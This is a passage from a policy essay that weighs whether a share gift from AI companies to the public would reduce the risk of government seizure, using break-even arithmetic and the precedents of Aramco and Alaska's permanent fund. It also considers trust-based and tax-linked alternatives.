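If the yearly probability of seizure is 1%, which is probably too high for an American company, the ten-year risk is just below the break-even point. OpenAI's owners would be giving up $62.5 billion to avoid an expected loss of about $60 billion. If the yearly probability is 3%, or 26.3% over ten years, the gift would have to reduce it to below about 1.9% a year for the owners to come out ahead.

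Compensation weakens the case for the gift. If a court made the government pay half the value of what it took, a gift that removed the risk would be worthwhile only if the risk had been above 20%. If the court ordered full payment, the gift would provide almost no useful protection.

The calculation leaves out benefits unrelated to seizure. A company on good terms with officials might get faster approval for data centres, exports or new models. Any such benefit would repay a 5% gift if it raised the company's value by about 5.3%. For Anthropic, $83 billion is about 15 months of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so approvals would repay the gift only if they came much sooner or lastingly improved its position against rivals. Founders and employees may also value the good the money does, and a gift might help recruit researchers who want their work to benefit the public. But the public should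 not want approval of a powerful model to depend on whether its maker has given shares away.

It also leaves out who the gift would protect. A bill covering every large AI company depends on public feeling about the whole industry, so Anthropic's owners would pay for a gift that also protected OpenAI and Google. Each company would do best if only the others gave. This gives OpenAI a good commercial reason to want its rivals to hand over 5% as well. A law that applied to all of them would solve the problem better than separate promises.

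A gift of money or shares also does not address military motives for a takeover. If the Pentagon accounted for half of a 30% takeover risk, the gift would have to remove nearly 60% of the other half to break even.

### How a state shareholding can lead to further demands

A gift could also raise the risk. Once a government accepts a small stake, it and the company have agreed that the public is entitled to part of the business, and later governments can argue about how large that part should be. After the federal stake in Intel gained value, President Trump reportedly said in May 2026 that he should have negotiated for a larger one.

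Saudi Arabia's purchase of Aramco, the American-owned company that produced its oil, went much further. Under a 1972 agreement, the state bought 25% at the start of 1973 and was to reach 51% in stages by the early 1980s. That schedule lasted less than two years, because oil prices rose sharply and gave the government a strong reason to ignore it. The state had 60% by 1974 and all of the company by 1980. Foreign owners in Saudi Arabia could not rely on anything like the American courts, so the case shows how a small stake can grow but not how often that happens in a country like the United States.

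Alaska's experience suggests another risk, which is that people who receive a share of an industry's income may reasonably want a larger one. The state's permanent fund, which OpenAI's reported proposal resembles, has paid residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982. The dividend made Alaskans very protective of the fund but not of the oil companies. In 2007 the state raised its tax on oil profits, and the following year, when oil prices were high, it paid every eligible resident an extra $1,200.

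A company can reduce this danger by giving non-voting shares to a trust that neither it nor the president controls. Officials would then have no position in the company from which to ask for more. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a plan for such a trust, which would hold AI windfalls for all humanity and pay a basic income to the poorest people first. American voters might prefer a trust for Americans, but that would leave out people abroad whose jobs and writing AI also affects.

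The contract could also link the gift to taxes. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that a windfall clause might release a company from its payments if those payments and its taxes together passed some reasonable limit. A government that wanted more would then have to weigh the new revenue against what the public would lose from the gift. This would make further demands less attractive, but also let a company use money it had promised to the public as an argument against being taxed.
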